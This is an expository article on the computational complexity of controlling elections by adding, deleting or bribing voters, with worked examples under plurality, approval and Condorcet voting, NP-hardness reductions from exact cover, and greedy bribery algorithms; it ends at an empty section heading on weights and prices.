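# The computational complexity of controlling elections by adding, deleting and bribing voters

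## Voting rules, election attacks and computational hardness

Computational social choice, a field between computer science and economics, uses algorithm design and complexity theory to study collective decisions, especially voting. One of its oldest questions is how much computation it takes to find out whether an outsider can successfully attack an election. The attacker is assumed to know how everyone will vote, and can bring a few more voters to the polls, keep a few away, or pay some of them to change their ballots. Since 1992, researchers have answered this question for many voting rules, and the answer depends on the rule, the attacker's goal and the prices the voters charge. The problem can be solved quickly for some rules, but for others no known algorithm is fast on every input. Some researchers have hoped that this difficulty could protect elections.

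### One election, four winners

An election consists of a set of candidates and a list of votes. A vote is normally a ranking of all the candidates without ties. The main exception is approval voting, in which each voter names the candidates they find acceptable. A voting rule takes the candidates and votes and returns the winner, or several winners if candidates tie for first.

Nine voters choose among Ada, Ben, Cleo and Dan. The last column gives the ballots they would cast under approval voting.

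| Number of voters | Ranking, best to worst | Approves of |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Ada, Cleo, Ben, Dan | Ada |
| 2 | Ben, Dan, Cleo, Ada | Ben, Dan |
| 2 | Cleo, Ben, Dan, Ada | Cleo |
| 2 | Dan, Ben, Cleo, Ada | Dan |

Plurality counts only first places, so Ada wins with three votes to two for each of the others, although the other six voters all rank her last. The Borda rule gives three points for a first place, two for a second, one for a third and none for a fourth (with m candidates, the points run from m − 1 down to 0). Under this rule Ben wins with 17 points, ahead of Cleo with 16, Dan with 12 and Ada with 9. Under approval voting, Dan wins with four approvals to Ada's three.

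Cleo, the remaining candidate, also has a good claim, because a majority of voters prefer her to each of her rivals. She beats Ada by 6 to 3, and Ben and Dan by 5 to 4 each. A candidate who wins all such pairwise contests is the Condorcet winner. There is never more than one, and there may be none, because majority preferences can be cyclic. For example, if three voters rank the candidates x, y, z; y, z, x; and z, x, y, then x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, each by two to one. In the complexity literature, "Condorcet voting" means electing the Condorcet winner if one exists and nobody otherwise.

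Plurality and Borda are both scoring rules, which assign a fixed number of points to each position in a ranking and add up each candidate's points. The next table defines two more scoring rules and four rules of other kinds. The definition of Schulze's rule follows the survey *Control in Computational Social Choice* (2025), and the others follow Brandt, Conitzer and colleagues (2016), in *Handbook of Computational Social Choice*.

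| Rule | How it picks a winner | Result for the nine voters |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | One point from every voter except those who put the candidate last | Ben and Cleo tie with 9 |
| k-approval | One point for each place among a voter's top k | Ben, with 6 (for k = 2) |
| Copeland with tie value α | One point for each rival beaten in a pairwise contest, α points (between 0 and 1) for each draw | Cleo, with 3 |
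| Maximin | A candidate's score is the number of supporters in his or her worst pairwise contest; the highest score wins | Cleo, with 5 |
| Bucklin | Find the smallest number of top places within which some candidate has a majority of voters; the candidate with the most voters at that depth wins | Ben, on 6 ballots at depth two |
| Schulze | A chain of pairwise victories is as strong as its narrowest margin; a winner's strongest chain to each rival is at least as strong as the rival's strongest chain back | Cleo |

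Copeland, maximin and Schulze always elect the Condorcet winner when there is one, so all three elect the same candidate here. With nine voters and no ties in the rankings, no pairwise contest can be a draw, so α does not affect the result, though it matters a good deal in some of the complexity results. Copeland with α = 1 is also called Llull, after the medieval philosopher who proposed it.

A few other rules appear less often. Single transferable vote (STV) repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places and transfers those ballots to the next remaining candidate. Ranked pairs considers the pairwise victories from the largest margin to the smallest, keeps each one that does not contradict those already kept, and elects the candidate at the top of the resulting order. In range voting, each voter scores every candidate from 0 to some maximum, and the highest total wins.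 Normalized range voting first rescales each ballot to use the full range. Fallback voting applies Bucklin to rankings of approved candidates only, and elects the candidate with the most approvals if nobody reaches a majority.

### Manipulation, control and bribery

Suppose the election above uses plurality and somebody wants Ben to win instead of Ada. They could attempt this in three ways, which researchers strictly distinguish.

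In manipulation, the voters themselves misreport their preferences. Cleo's two supporters prefer Ben to Ada, so they can rank Ben first, and he then wins with four votes.

In control, an outside agent called the chair changes who takes part in an election but leaves every ballot as it is. The chair might find two unregistered supporters of Ben and get them to the polls, or might keep some of the other voters at home. The chair can also change the list of candidates, or split candidates or voters into groups that hold preliminary rounds. Adding voters models legitimate activities, such as registration drives and lifts to the polling station, as well as ballot stuffing.

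In bribery, the candidates and voters stay fixed, and an outside agent, the briber, pays voters to change their ballots. Bribing one of Ada's supporters to vote for Ben is enough for Ben to win, since the count becomes three for Ben and two for everybody else. Faliszewski and Rothe (2016), in *Control and Bribery in Voting*, likewise distinguish attacks on the structure of an election from attacks on its votes. Bribery still resembles both control and manipulation, because the briber must choose which voters to approach, as a chair does, and then decide how each of them should vote, as a manipulator does.

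Either agent may have a constructive goal, to make a chosen candidate win, or a destructive one, to stop a chosen candidate from winning. The definition of winning must account for ties, which are common in small examples and in hardness proofs. In the unique-winner model, a constructive attacker succeeds only if the favoured candidate wins alone, and a destructive attacker succeeds if the targeted candidate does not win alone. In the nonunique-winner model, a tie for first place is enough for a constructive attacker, so a destructive attacker must keep the targeted candidate from winning or tying for first.

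The choice between the two winner models can matter a lot in a single election. If the chair wants Ben to tie for first under plurality, deleting one of Ada's voters is enough, since all four candidates then have two votes. If Ben must win alone, the chair has to delete two of Ada's voters, one of Cleo's and one of Dan's. The choice rarely affects the computational complexity, though, and Brandt and colleagues report that proofs for one model usually carry over to the other with small repairs. Papers on control have mostly used the unique-winner model, and papers on manipulation the nonunique-winner model. *A Richer Understanding of the Complexity of Election Systems* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues, 2006) attributes this largely to taste and to choices in the founding papers.

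Unless otherwise noted, the attacker knows every vote. No real campaign manager has this much information, but the assumption strengthens hardness results, since a problem that is hard with perfect information remains hard for someone who also has to guess the votes.

### Why anyone asked how hard it is

The research started from a discouraging result in economics, which the same nine voters can illustrate. Under Borda, Ben beats Cleo by 17 points to 16. One of Cleo's two supporters, whose honest ranking is Cleo, Ben, Dan, Ada, can change the outcome by lying about her second choice. If she submits Cleo, Dan, Ada, Ben instead, Ben drops to 15 points and Cleo wins.

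Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that this problem extends well beyond Borda. If a rule always names a single winner from three or more candidates and accepts every possible ranking, then at least one of three things is true: one fixed voter always gets his or her favourite, some candidate can never win, or a voter can sometimes gain by misreporting his or her preferences. Nobody would accept a dictator or an unelectable candidate in an ordinary election, so every such rule worth using is open to manipulation.

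There are ways around the theorem, but each has drawbacks. If all voters see the candidates along one left-to-right line and like them less the further they are from their own favourite, electing the median voter's favourite gives nobody a reason to lie. However, an election organiser cannot ensure that voters have such preferences. Adding randomness also helps little. Gibbard showed in 1977 that a lottery-based rule is proof against manipulation only if it amounts to choosing at random among rules in which either one voter decides or only two candidates can win.

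Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989), in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, proposed a different way around the theorem. The theorem guarantees that a profitable lie exists in some elections, but not that a voter can find it. If finding it takes more computation than anyone can carry out, the rule may be safe in practice even though it is manipulable in principle.

Their first result was discouraging for this idea, because a simple greedy procedure finds the lie for many familiar rules. The manipulator puts her candidate on top, then fills each lower place with any remaining candidate who can go there without stopping her candidate from winning. If no one can fill a place, she gives up. In our example, the other eight voters give Ben 15 points, Cleo 13, Dan 11 and Ada 9. Cleo's supporter puts Cleo first, which brings her to 16. Ben cannot go second, because he would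 have 17, but Dan can. Ben would tie at 16 in third place, so Ada goes there and Ben goes last, which gives the ballot shown above. Bartholdi and colleagues proved that under plurality, Borda, maximin or Copeland, the procedure finds a successful ballot whenever one exists, and does so in a modest number of steps.

They also found a rule under which this method fails. Second-order Copeland breaks ties in the Copeland score by adding up the Copeland scores of the rivals each candidate has beaten. Chess federations have used such tie-breaks in tournaments. The order of candidates far down the ballot affects the tie-break scores of those near the top, because it changes how much a victory over each lower candidate adds. Filling in the ballot one place at a time therefore no longer works, and they proved that deciding whether a successful ballot exists is NP-complete, a term the next part explains.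 Computing the winner remains easy.

That last condition matters because making the winner hard to compute does not protect an election. In a companion paper of the same year, they showed that this problem arises under a rule devised by Lewis Carroll (Charles Dodgson), which elects the candidate who needs the fewest swaps of adjacent candidates in voters' rankings to become the Condorcet winner. Under this rule, it is NP-hard to tell whether a given candidate has won. The aim is to find rules whose winners are quick to compute but whose attacks are hard to compute, and every rule described so far except Carroll's meets the first requirement.

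Bartholdi and James Orlin added STV to the list of hard-to-manipulate rules in 1991. In 1992 Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick began the study of control by extending the question from voters who lie to chairs who add or delete voters. Piotr Faliszewski, Edith Hemaspaandra and Lane Hemaspaandra introduced bribery in 2006.

### P, NP and a puzzle about triples

Complexity theory studies yes-or-no questions, such as "can the chair make this candidate win by deleting at most k voters?", and measures how the time needed to answer them grows with the size of the input. The class P contains the questions that some algorithm answers in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. The class NP contains the questions for which a "yes" can be checked in polynomial time given suitable evidence. Voter deletion is in NP for every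 voting rule whose winners can be found in polynomial time, because anyone given a list of voters to delete can remove them and recount the votes to check whether the candidate wins.

A chair looking for a set of voters to delete could try all 512 possible sets in an election with nine voters, but with 300 voters there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ sets. The question for each voting rule is therefore whether there is a faster method than searching through them all.

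Proofs that there is probably no shortcut often start from a puzzle called exact cover by 3-sets, or X3C. The input is a set of 3k elements and a collection of three-element sets drawn from it. The question is whether k of those sets cover every element exactly once. Take the elements 1 to 6, so that k = 2, and the sets

- S₁ = {1, 2, 3}
- S₂ = {2, 3, 4}
- S₃ = {2, 5, 6}
- S₄ = {4, 5, 6}

Element 1 occurs only in S₁, so S₁ must be in the cover. S₄ contains exactly the remaining elements, so the answer is yes, though it would be no without S₄. Small cases can be solved by this kind of reasoning, but with 60 elements and 60 sets there are already about 4 × 10¹⁵ ways to choose 20 sets, and nobody has found a polynomial-time method that works on every input.

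X3C is NP-complete, which means that it belongs to NP and that every other problem in NP can be reduced to it, or translated into it in polynomial time without changing the answer. A fast algorithm for X3C would therefore give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. To show that an election problem is as hard as X3C, one reduces X3C to the election problem, so that a fast algorithm for the election problem would also solve X3C quickly. The election problem is then NP-hard, meaning that every problem in NP reduces to it, and if it also lies in NP, it is NP-complete.

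The *Handbook* sketches a reduction of this kind for approval voting with a chair who deletes voters, and the small puzzle shows how it works. Make each of the six elements a candidate and add a seventh candidate, p, whom the chair wants to win alone. There are eight voters. Four of them stand for the four sets, and each approves of exactly the three elements in his or her set. The other four all approve of p, and their remaining approvals serve as padding, to bring every candidate to the same total:

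| Voter | Approves of |
|---|---|
| S₁ | 1, 2, 3 |
| S₂ | 2, 3, 4 |
| S₃ | 2, 5, 6 |
| S₄ | 4, 5, 6 |
| v₁ | p, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| v₂ | p, 1, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| v₃ | p, 1 |
| v₄ | p |

Every candidate now has four approvals, and the chair may delete two voters. For p to win alone, each of the six others must lose more approvals than p does. Deleting one of the v voters doesn't help, because it removes one approval from p and at most one from any other candidate. The chair must therefore delete two set voters who between them approve of all six elements. Each approves of three, so their sets are disjoint and form an exact cover. Deleting S₁ and S₄ leaves p with four approvals and the six others with three each, whereas deleting S₂ and S₃ leaves element 1 tied with p.

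The same construction turns any X3C puzzle into an approval election with twice as many voters as sets, and the chair can succeed exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Deciding whether the chair can succeed is therefore NP-hard. The construction fails in the nonunique-winner model because p ties for first before anyone is deleted. Leaving out v₄ fixes this, since p then starts one approval behind and the chair needs an exact cover to make p tie for first.

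All of this assumes that P and NP are different classes, since otherwise NP-hard problems would have polynomial-time algorithms. Most researchers believe the classes differ, but nobody has proved it. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* column of 3 December 2026 described the question as still open, about a week after proofs had appeared that two related classes, VP and VNP, differ. On the same day, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow pointed out in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that the formal answer could differ from the practical one in either direction. P might equal NP but only through an algorithm too slow to run, or the classes might differ while existing software easily handles the cases people care about. The second possibility is the troubling one for elections, because an NP-hardness proof shows only that some inputs are hard.

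### The four verdicts

Researchers classify each voting rule by whether a given attack can succeed against it. A rule is immune to an attack if the attack can never change the result in the way the attacker wants. For example, Condorcet voting is immune to a chair who tries to make a candidate win by adding rivals, because if she already loses a pairwise contest, she still loses it after the rivals are added. A rule that is not immune is susceptible, which means only that the attack works in at least one election.

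A susceptible rule is vulnerable to an attack if a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether the attack can succeed, and resistant if that decision is NP-hard. The reduction above shows that approval voting is resistant to constructive control by deleting voters.

Immunity to attacks on the electorate would be a defect in a voting rule. As Brandt and colleagues observe, a sensible rule ought to let a candidate win once enough people who rank him or her first have joined the election, and any rule with that property is susceptible to a chair who adds voters. For voter control and bribery, the question is therefore nearly always whether a rule is vulnerable or resistant.

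"Vulnerable" and "resistant" are stronger words in ordinary English than in their technical sense. An attack on a vulnerable rule may still have to involve many voters. For example, an algorithm may quickly find that the chair would have to delete a third of the electorate. Under a resistant rule, adding a single voter, whom anyone could identify, may be enough to change the result of a particular election. The terms describe how hard it is to compute an attack across all possible elections, not how many voters the attack requires.

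## Adding and deleting voters to make a candidate win

In constructive control by adding voters (CCAV), the input is a set of candidates (including a favoured candidate p), a list V of registered votes, a list W of unregistered votes and a limit k. All votes in V count, and the question is whether the chair can make p the sole winner by adding at most k votes from W. In constructive control by deleting voters (CCDV), there is no W, and the question is whether the chair can make p the sole winner by removing at most k votes from V. A fast algorithm for either problem can also be used to find the smallest number of voters the chair needs to add or delete, by trying k = 0, 1, 2 and so on.

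Some everyday decisions keep voters away, just as a turnout drive adds them. *Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues, 2008) mentions holding an election on a date that is inconvenient for one group, such as a holiday, and choosing a polling place that people can reach only by car or through a dangerous area. *Anyone but Him* (Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe, 2005) gives the example of a lecturer who hands out course evaluations on a day when some of the discontented students are away. The chair in the model is more precise than most of these people because the chair picks voters one by one. A remote polling place, for example, keeps away everyone without a car, whoever they support.

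### Plurality

Suppose that 161 people have registered and that their first choices are as follows.

| | Ada | Cleo | Ben | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First places | 50 | 47 | 44 | 20 |

The chair wants Ben to win alone. Adding voters helps only if they rank Ben first, since everyone else gives a vote to a rival. Ben needs 51 votes to pass Ada, seven more than he has. The chair succeeds if the limit on additions is at least seven and at least seven unregistered voters rank Ben first. In general, if p has s first places and the strongest rival has M, the chair must add M − s + 1 voters who rank p first, or none if p already leads.

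If the chair deletes voters, Ben's own voters should stay, and every rival must end up with at most 43 votes. The chair must therefore delete seven of Ada's voters and four of Cleo's, 11 in total. Dan already has few enough votes. In general, the minimum number of deletions is the sum of s(c) − s + 1 over all rivals c whose score s(c) is at least s, because each deletion lowers only one candidate's score. If nobody ranks p first, the formula does not apply and deletion cannot make p win, because no rival's score can fall below zero.

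With a limit of ten, the chair can make Ben win by adding voters but not by deleting them. Adding a supporter gains Ben one vote against every rival, while deleting a rival's supporter gains him one vote against only that rival. If a tie for first place were enough, six additions or nine deletions would suffice, both within the limit.

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick showed in 1992 that plurality is vulnerable to control by adding or deleting voters. In one pass through the ballots, the chair can work out whether control is possible and which voters to add or delete. Hemaspaandra and colleagues call a rule "certifiably vulnerable" when a polynomial-time algorithm finds a smallest successful set of voters, rather than only deciding whether one exists.

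### Adding approval ballots

Under approval voting, a new supporter of p may also approve of some of p's rivals, so it matters which supporters the chair adds. Hemaspaandra and colleagues proved that this choice makes CCAV NP-hard. Their reduction is from X3C, the problem of deciding whether k of the given three-element sets cover 3k elements exactly once.

Each element becomes a candidate, and p joins them. The k − 2 registered voters approve of every element but not of p. Each set becomes one unregistered voter, who approves of p and of the three elements in the set. The chair may add at most k voters. The construction requires k ≥ 2, but a puzzle with k = 1 can be solved by checking whether one set contains all three elements.

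In one example, k = 3, the elements are 1 to 9, and the sets are 123, 456, 789 and 147. The one registered voter approves of all nine elements, and four other voters are unregistered. The table shows the approvals before and after the chair adds three voters, for two possible choices of the three.

| | p | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
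| After adding 123, 456, 789 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| After adding 147, 456, 789 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The first choice is an exact cover, so p is the only winner. In the second, elements 4 and 7 are each in two of the chosen sets, so each gains two approvals and ties with p.

One direction of the general proof assumes that the puzzle has an exact cover. The chair adds the k voters who correspond to the cover. Then p has k approvals and each element has (k − 2) + 1 = k − 1, so p wins alone.

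For the other direction, suppose that the chair can make p win alone by adding j voters, where j is at most k. Then p has j approvals. Each element started with k − 2 approvals and can't lose any, so j must be at least k − 1. If j were exactly k − 1, p could win only if no element gained an approval, but every added voter approves of three elements. So j equals k, and no element can gain more than one approval. The k added voters give 3k approvals to the 3k elements, so each element gains exactly one, and the k sets form an exact cover.

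The limit on how many voters the chair can add matters to this proof. If the chair in the example could add all four voters, p would win with four approvals, because no element would have more than three.

### Deleting approval ballots

Hemaspaandra and colleagues' construction for deleting voters gives every candidate the same number of approvals before any voters are deleted. The eight-voter election with p and the elements 1 to 6 is a small example.

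For a puzzle with n sets, the election has n set voters, each of whom approves of the three elements in one set. Another n voters, v₁ to vₙ, approve of p. If an element b lies in ℓ of the sets, the first n − ℓ of these other voters also approve of b, so b and p each have n approvals. The chair may delete at most k voters.

In the puzzle with nine elements, n is 4. Elements 1, 4 and 7 lie in two sets each, so v₁ and v₂ approve of them. The other six elements lie in one set each, so v₁, v₂ and v₃ approve of them. Voter v₄ approves only of p. All ten candidates have four approvals.

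If the puzzle has an exact cover, deleting the k voters for its sets removes one approval from every element and none from p, so p is the only winner.

The proof of the converse follows the argument for the eight voters. Deleting a voter who approves of p never helps, so we can assume the chair deletes only set voters. Every element must lose at least one approval, so the sets of the deleted voters must together contain all 3k elements. Since there are at most k of these sets and each has three elements, they must form an exact cover.

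In the example, deleting the voters for 147, 456 and 789 fails, as adding them did. Adding them fails because 4 and 7 gain too much, whereas deleting them fails because 2 and 3 lose nothing and stay level with p. Addition requires sets that do not overlap, and deletion requires sets that together cover every element. With k sets of three and 3k elements, these requirements are equivalent, so both proofs can use the same puzzle.

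### Adding voters under Condorcet voting

Under Condorcet voting, p wins only by beating every other candidate in a pairwise contest. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proved in 1992 that this rule is resistant to CCAV. *Approximating Electoral Control Problems* (Bui, Chavrimootoo and colleagues, 2025) gives a version of the 1992 reduction from X3C, for k ≥ 3. The candidates are p, the 3k elements and another rival, r.

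| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| k − 1 registered | All elements, p, r |
| 2 registered | p, r, all elements |
| 1 unregistered for each set | The elements in the set, r, p, all other elements |

All k + 1 registered voters prefer p to r, but for each element, k − 1 of them prefer it to p and only two prefer p. Each unregistered voter added reduces p's lead over r by one. The chair can add at most k of them, because one more would tie r with p.

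In the example with k = 3, p starts with a 4–0 lead over r and a 2–2 tie with every element. If the chair adds the voters for 123, 456 and 789, each element gains one supporter against p, and p gains two against it. p then beats r and all nine elements, each by 4 to 3. If the chair instead adds the voters for 147, 456 and 789, element 4 beats p by 4 to 3. Adding all four voters, which would have worked under approval voting, leaves p and r tied at 4 to 4.

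The same count works for any k. Suppose that the chair adds j voters and that t of them rank a given element above p. Then p has 2 + j − t supporters in that contest and the element has k − 1 + t, so p wins only if 2t is less than j − k + 3. When j equals k, t can be 0 or 1. When j is smaller than k, t must be 0 for every element, which is impossible if the chair adds anyone, because each unregistered voter ranks three elements above p. Adding nobody fails too, since p does not beat the elements at the start. The chair must therefore add exactly k voters, and no element may rank above p on more than one of their ballots. These ballots have 3k places above p and there are 3k elements, so each element fills exactly one place, and the sets form an exact cover. Conversely, adding the voters of an exact cover gives p a one-vote win in every contest.

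### A flawed proof for deletion and its repair

The 1992 paper also concluded that Condorcet voting resists CCDV. Faliszewski and colleagues noticed that the proof relied on voters who were indifferent between several candidates, although the paper's model required voters to rank candidates without ties.

A reduction proves that a problem is hard only if every election it constructs is a legal input to that problem. If a voter is indifferent between p and a rival, deleting that voter does not affect the contest between them, so the designer of a reduction can use ties to choose which contests a deletion changes. This is impossible with strict rankings, because each deletion changes p's margin against every rival by one vote. The 1992 argument relied on ballots with ties, so it left open whether the problem was easy for strict rankings.

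Faliszewski and colleagues gave a new proof of the result, using an election they had built for Copeland voting. They derived the election from an X3C instance with 3k elements and n sets, where k is at least 3 and n is at least k. Its candidates are p, r and the elements.

| Number of voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| n − 1 | All elements, p, r |
| n − k + 2 | p, r, all elements |
| 1 for each set (the set's main voter) | r, elements outside the set, p, elements in the set |
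| 1 for each set (the set's mirror voter) | r, elements in the set, p, elements outside the set |

For each element, a set's main voter and mirror voter disagree about whether p ranks above it. Their votes cancel out while both are present, a neutral effect that a single strict ballot cannot have. With the remaining voters counted, r leads p by k − 1 votes and each element leads p by k − 3, which is a tie when k is 3. The chair may delete at most k voters.

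Suppose the puzzle has an exact cover and the chair deletes the main voters of the k sets in the cover. All of these voters prefer r to p, so r's lead of k − 1 becomes a one-vote win for p. Each element lies in exactly one of the sets, so k − 1 of the deleted voters preferred that element to p and one preferred p. The element's margin over p therefore falls by k − 2, and p beats it by one vote too.

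For the converse, p must make up r's lead of k − 1 and win by at least one, so the chair must delete k voters who all prefer r to p. Only the main voters and the mirror voters do. Each element leads p by k − 3, and p can overtake it only if at most one of the k deleted voters ranked p above it. Across all 3k elements, the deleted voters can therefore have ranked p above an element at most 3k times. A main voter does so three times and a mirror voter 3k − 3 times. If even one deleted voter were a mirror voter, the total would be at least (3k − 3) + 3(k − 1) = 6k − 6, which is more than 3k when k is at least 3. So all k deleted voters are main voters. Their sets contain 3k elements in all, with no repetition, and therefore form an exact cover.

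For the nine-element puzzle, the election has 14 voters. At the start, r beats p 8 to 6, and p ties every element 7 to 7. If the chair deletes the main voters for 123, 456 and 789, p beats every other candidate 6 to 5. If the chair instead deletes the main voters for 147, 456 and 789, p still beats r 6 to 5 but loses to element 4 by 6 to 5.

The 1992 claim was therefore correct, though a valid proof came sixteen years later. In the same paper, Faliszewski and colleagues also fixed the same error in the proof of a related result about splitting the voters into two groups that hold preliminary rounds.

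### A chair without a limit

Controlling approval voting is hard only when the chair can add or delete at most k voters. Without that limit, a chair adding voters would bring in every unregistered voter who approves of p. None of them can reduce p's lead over anyone, so if p still fails to win, no other choice would have worked. A chair deleting voters would likewise remove everyone who does not approve of p. Similar methods work for plurality.

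Under Condorcet voting, control without a limit on the number of voters added or deleted has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P equals NP. The reduction for adding voters already proves this for additions, because with candidate r in the election, p cannot win if the chair adds more than k voters. The repaired proof for deletion does not work without a limit, because some voters in that election rank p first, and the chair could make p win by deleting everybody except one of them. Bui and colleagues designed an election in which nobody ranks p first, and used it to prove that CCDV remains NP-complete without a limit. They describe the result as surprising, since one would expect a successful set of deletions to be easy to find when any number is allowed.

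The proof starts from the hitting set problem, which asks whether one can choose k elements so that every set in a given collection contains at least one of them. Each element becomes a voter, and the chair chooses an element by letting its voter stay. Another k + 1 voters, the fixed voters, prefer p to a candidate e, while all the element voters prefer e to p, so p beats e only if at most k element voters stay. Each fixed voter also has a corresponding candidate, labelled d₁, d₂ and so on. Fixed voters rank p above their own d candidate but below all the other d candidates, and the element voters rank p above every d candidate. To beat all the d candidates, p therefore needs at least k element voters to stay.

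The chair cannot make p win by deleting a fixed voter. If the chair deletes the first one, for instance, every remaining voter ranks exactly one of d₁ and e above p, so p cannot beat both. Exactly k element voters must stay. Each set is also a candidate. One fixed voter ranks all the sets above p and the other k rank them below p, while each element voter ranks p above only the sets that contain that voter's element. If a set contains none of the elements whose voters stay, it beats p by k + 1 votes to k, so p wins only if those elements hit every set.

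This difference between the rules affects how much their resistance can protect an election. A campaign seldom needs the smallest possible set of voters, and a somewhat larger one may serve it just as well. For approval voting, Bui and colleagues give a polynomial-time method that finds a successful set of voters to add or delete whenever one exists. This set exceeds the smallest one by at most a factor proportional to the logarithm of the number of rivals whom p must overtake. Unless P equals NP, no fast method can improve this guarantee by more than a constant factor. For Condorcet voting, they prove that no fast method can give any such guarantee unless P equals NP, because finding even one successful set is hard.

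### How many contests a ballot affects

The approximation method for approval voting uses a description of CCAV that also explains why plurality is easier. If p trails a rival c by d approvals, the chair must add at least d + 1 voters who approve of p but not of c to put p ahead. There is one such requirement for each rival who is level with p or ahead, and the chair must meet them all by adding at most k voters. An added voter may help p against one rival but not another. For example, a voter who approves of p and Ada but not of Cleo counts only towards the requirement for Cleo.

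Under plurality, the chair can choose which voters to add or delete without comparing different combinations of them. Each added supporter of p gains p one vote on every rival, and p's unregistered supporters are interchangeable, so the strongest rival determines how many the chair needs. Each deleted ballot takes a vote from only one rival, so the chair can work out how many to delete for each rival separately and add up the numbers.

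The chair's task is even harder under Condorcet voting, where voters rank the candidates, because a voter who helps p against some rivals usually hurts p against others. A ballot that ranks p in the middle reduces p's lead over every candidate ranked higher, whereas a ballot that approves of p never reduces p's lead. The difficulty also depends on p having to beat all the rivals at once. A chair who only wants to stop a candidate from winning needs just one rival to catch up, and Hemaspaandra and colleagues give polynomial-time algorithms for doing this under all three rules.

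In k-approval, each voter approves of k candidates, so plurality is the case k = 1. *The Complexity of Manipulating k-Approval Elections* (2010) proves that deleting voters to make a candidate win is already NP-hard when k = 3.

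## Bribing voters at a fixed price each

A briber may need fewer people than a chair who adds or deletes voters, because a briber can change ballots. In the plurality election with 161 voters, where Ada has 50 first places, Cleo 47, Ben 44 and Dan 20, the chair must add six voters or delete nine for Ben to tie for first. A briber need only pay three of Ada's voters to switch to Ben, since each switch gains Ben two votes on Ada and one on every other candidate. Ada, Cleo and Ben then have 47 votes each.

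*How Hard Is Bribery in Elections?* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra, 2006) gave the problem its standard form. Given a set of candidates, the votes, a favoured candidate p and a limit k, can the briber make p a winner by changing at most k ballots? A tie for first place counts as winning. Voters may have weights, like shareholders whose votes count in proportion to their shares. They may also have prices, in which case k is the briber's budget. A bribed voter casts whatever ballot the briber chooses, so reversing a ballot costs the same as swapping its last two candidates.

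The model also covers legal campaigning. Faliszewski and colleagues stress that a bribe in their sense is only a payment and implies no moral failure in the voter who takes it. In his doctoral thesis, *Manipulation of Elections* (2008), Faliszewski suggests treating a voter's price as the difficulty of persuading them, so that the briber is looking for a coalition able to change the result. A campaign deciding where to send its canvassers has the same problem, with a budget of hours instead of money. More recently, *Coalition Tactics* (2026) applies the budgeted model to parliamentary elections.

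A bribe in effect deletes one ballot and adds another. *Complexity Dichotomies for Unweighted Scoring Rules* (2016) therefore treats bribery as the deletion of voters followed by manipulation, but notes that the best deletions followed by the best new ballots may not be the best bribery. For example, with the 161 voters, the chair brings Ben level by deleting six of Ada's voters and three of Cleo's, whereas the briber can do so without bribing any of Cleo's.

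As with voter control, immunity is almost irrelevant to bribery. With enough money the briber can rewrite every ballot, and any reasonable rule elects p if all the voters put p first. A trivial rule under which every candidate always wins is immune. *Multimode Control Attacks on Elections* (2010) mentions a rule that is vulnerable to adding and deleting voters but immune to bribery. A rule that elects everyone when the number of ballots is odd and nobody when it is even would fit this description, because bribery does not change the number of ballots.

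### Plurality with equal voters

If all voters have the same weight and price, a greedy algorithm solves the problem for plurality. Until p is a winner, the briber picks any current winner and pays one of that candidate's voters to vote for p. The attack succeeds if p becomes a winner within k bribes.

If any set of t bribes makes p win, this one does too. It adds t votes to p's score, which is the most that t bribes can add. Each of those votes comes from whichever rival was leading at the time, so the strongest rival's score is also as low as t bribes can make it.

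### Weights or prices

Voters can also have different weights, with the limit still set on the number of people bribed. Suppose that Ada has three voters of weight 2 and one of weight 1, Cleo has two voters of weight 3, and Ben has none. Ada leads Cleo by 7 to 6. Bribing the heaviest voters first gives Ben both of Cleo's, but he then has 6 to Ada's 7 and needs a third bribe. Bribing one voter of weight 2 and one of weight 3 is enough, because it leaves Ben and Ada with 5 each and Cleo with 3.

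Repeatedly bribing the current leader's heaviest voter can also take more bribes than necessary. Faliszewski and Rothe give an example in which one candidate has nine voters of weight 1, two others have a single voter of weight 5 each, and p has none. This method takes five bribes, but bribing just the two heavy voters is enough for p to win by 10 votes to 9.

A correct algorithm combines the two ideas by fixing a target score T. For each rival with more than T votes, the briber buys that rival's heaviest voters until the rival has at most T. If p still has fewer than T, the briber buys the heaviest remaining voters, whoever they support, until p reaches T. The briber repeats this for several targets and keeps the cheapest result. In the election with Ada, Cleo and Ben, the targets give these results:

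| Target T | Weights bought to bring rivals down | Ben's votes at that point | Further weights bought | Bribes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | none | 0 | 3, 3, 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 3, 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 2, 3 | 5 | none | 2 |
| 3 | 2, 2, 3 | 7 | none | 3 |
| 1 | 2, 2, 2, 3, 3 | 12 | none | 5 |
| 0 | all six voters | 13 | none | 6 |

Trying every target up to the total weight would take too long if the weights had many digits. A briber who buys a given number of a rival's voters may as well buy the heaviest, since this takes the most weight from the rival and gives the most to p. The strongest rival's final score is therefore one that some rival has after losing none, one or more of his or her heaviest voters. There are at most as many such scores as there are voters and rivals together. The table skips 4 and 2 because neither Ada nor Cleo can end up with either score after losing her heaviest voters.

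The same method works if all voters have weight 1 but charge different prices. The briber then buys the cheapest voters instead of the heaviest, and can try every target from 0 to the number of voters. Greedy shortcuts also fail here. Suppose Ada has five voters who charge 3 each, Cleo has two who charge 1 each, and Ben has three. The briber can bring Ben level with Ada by buying one of her voters for 3 or both of Cleo's for 2, so starting with the leader's voters wastes money. If Cleo had only one voter, starting with the cheapest would waste money, because the briber would still have to buy one of Ada's.

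### Weights and prices together

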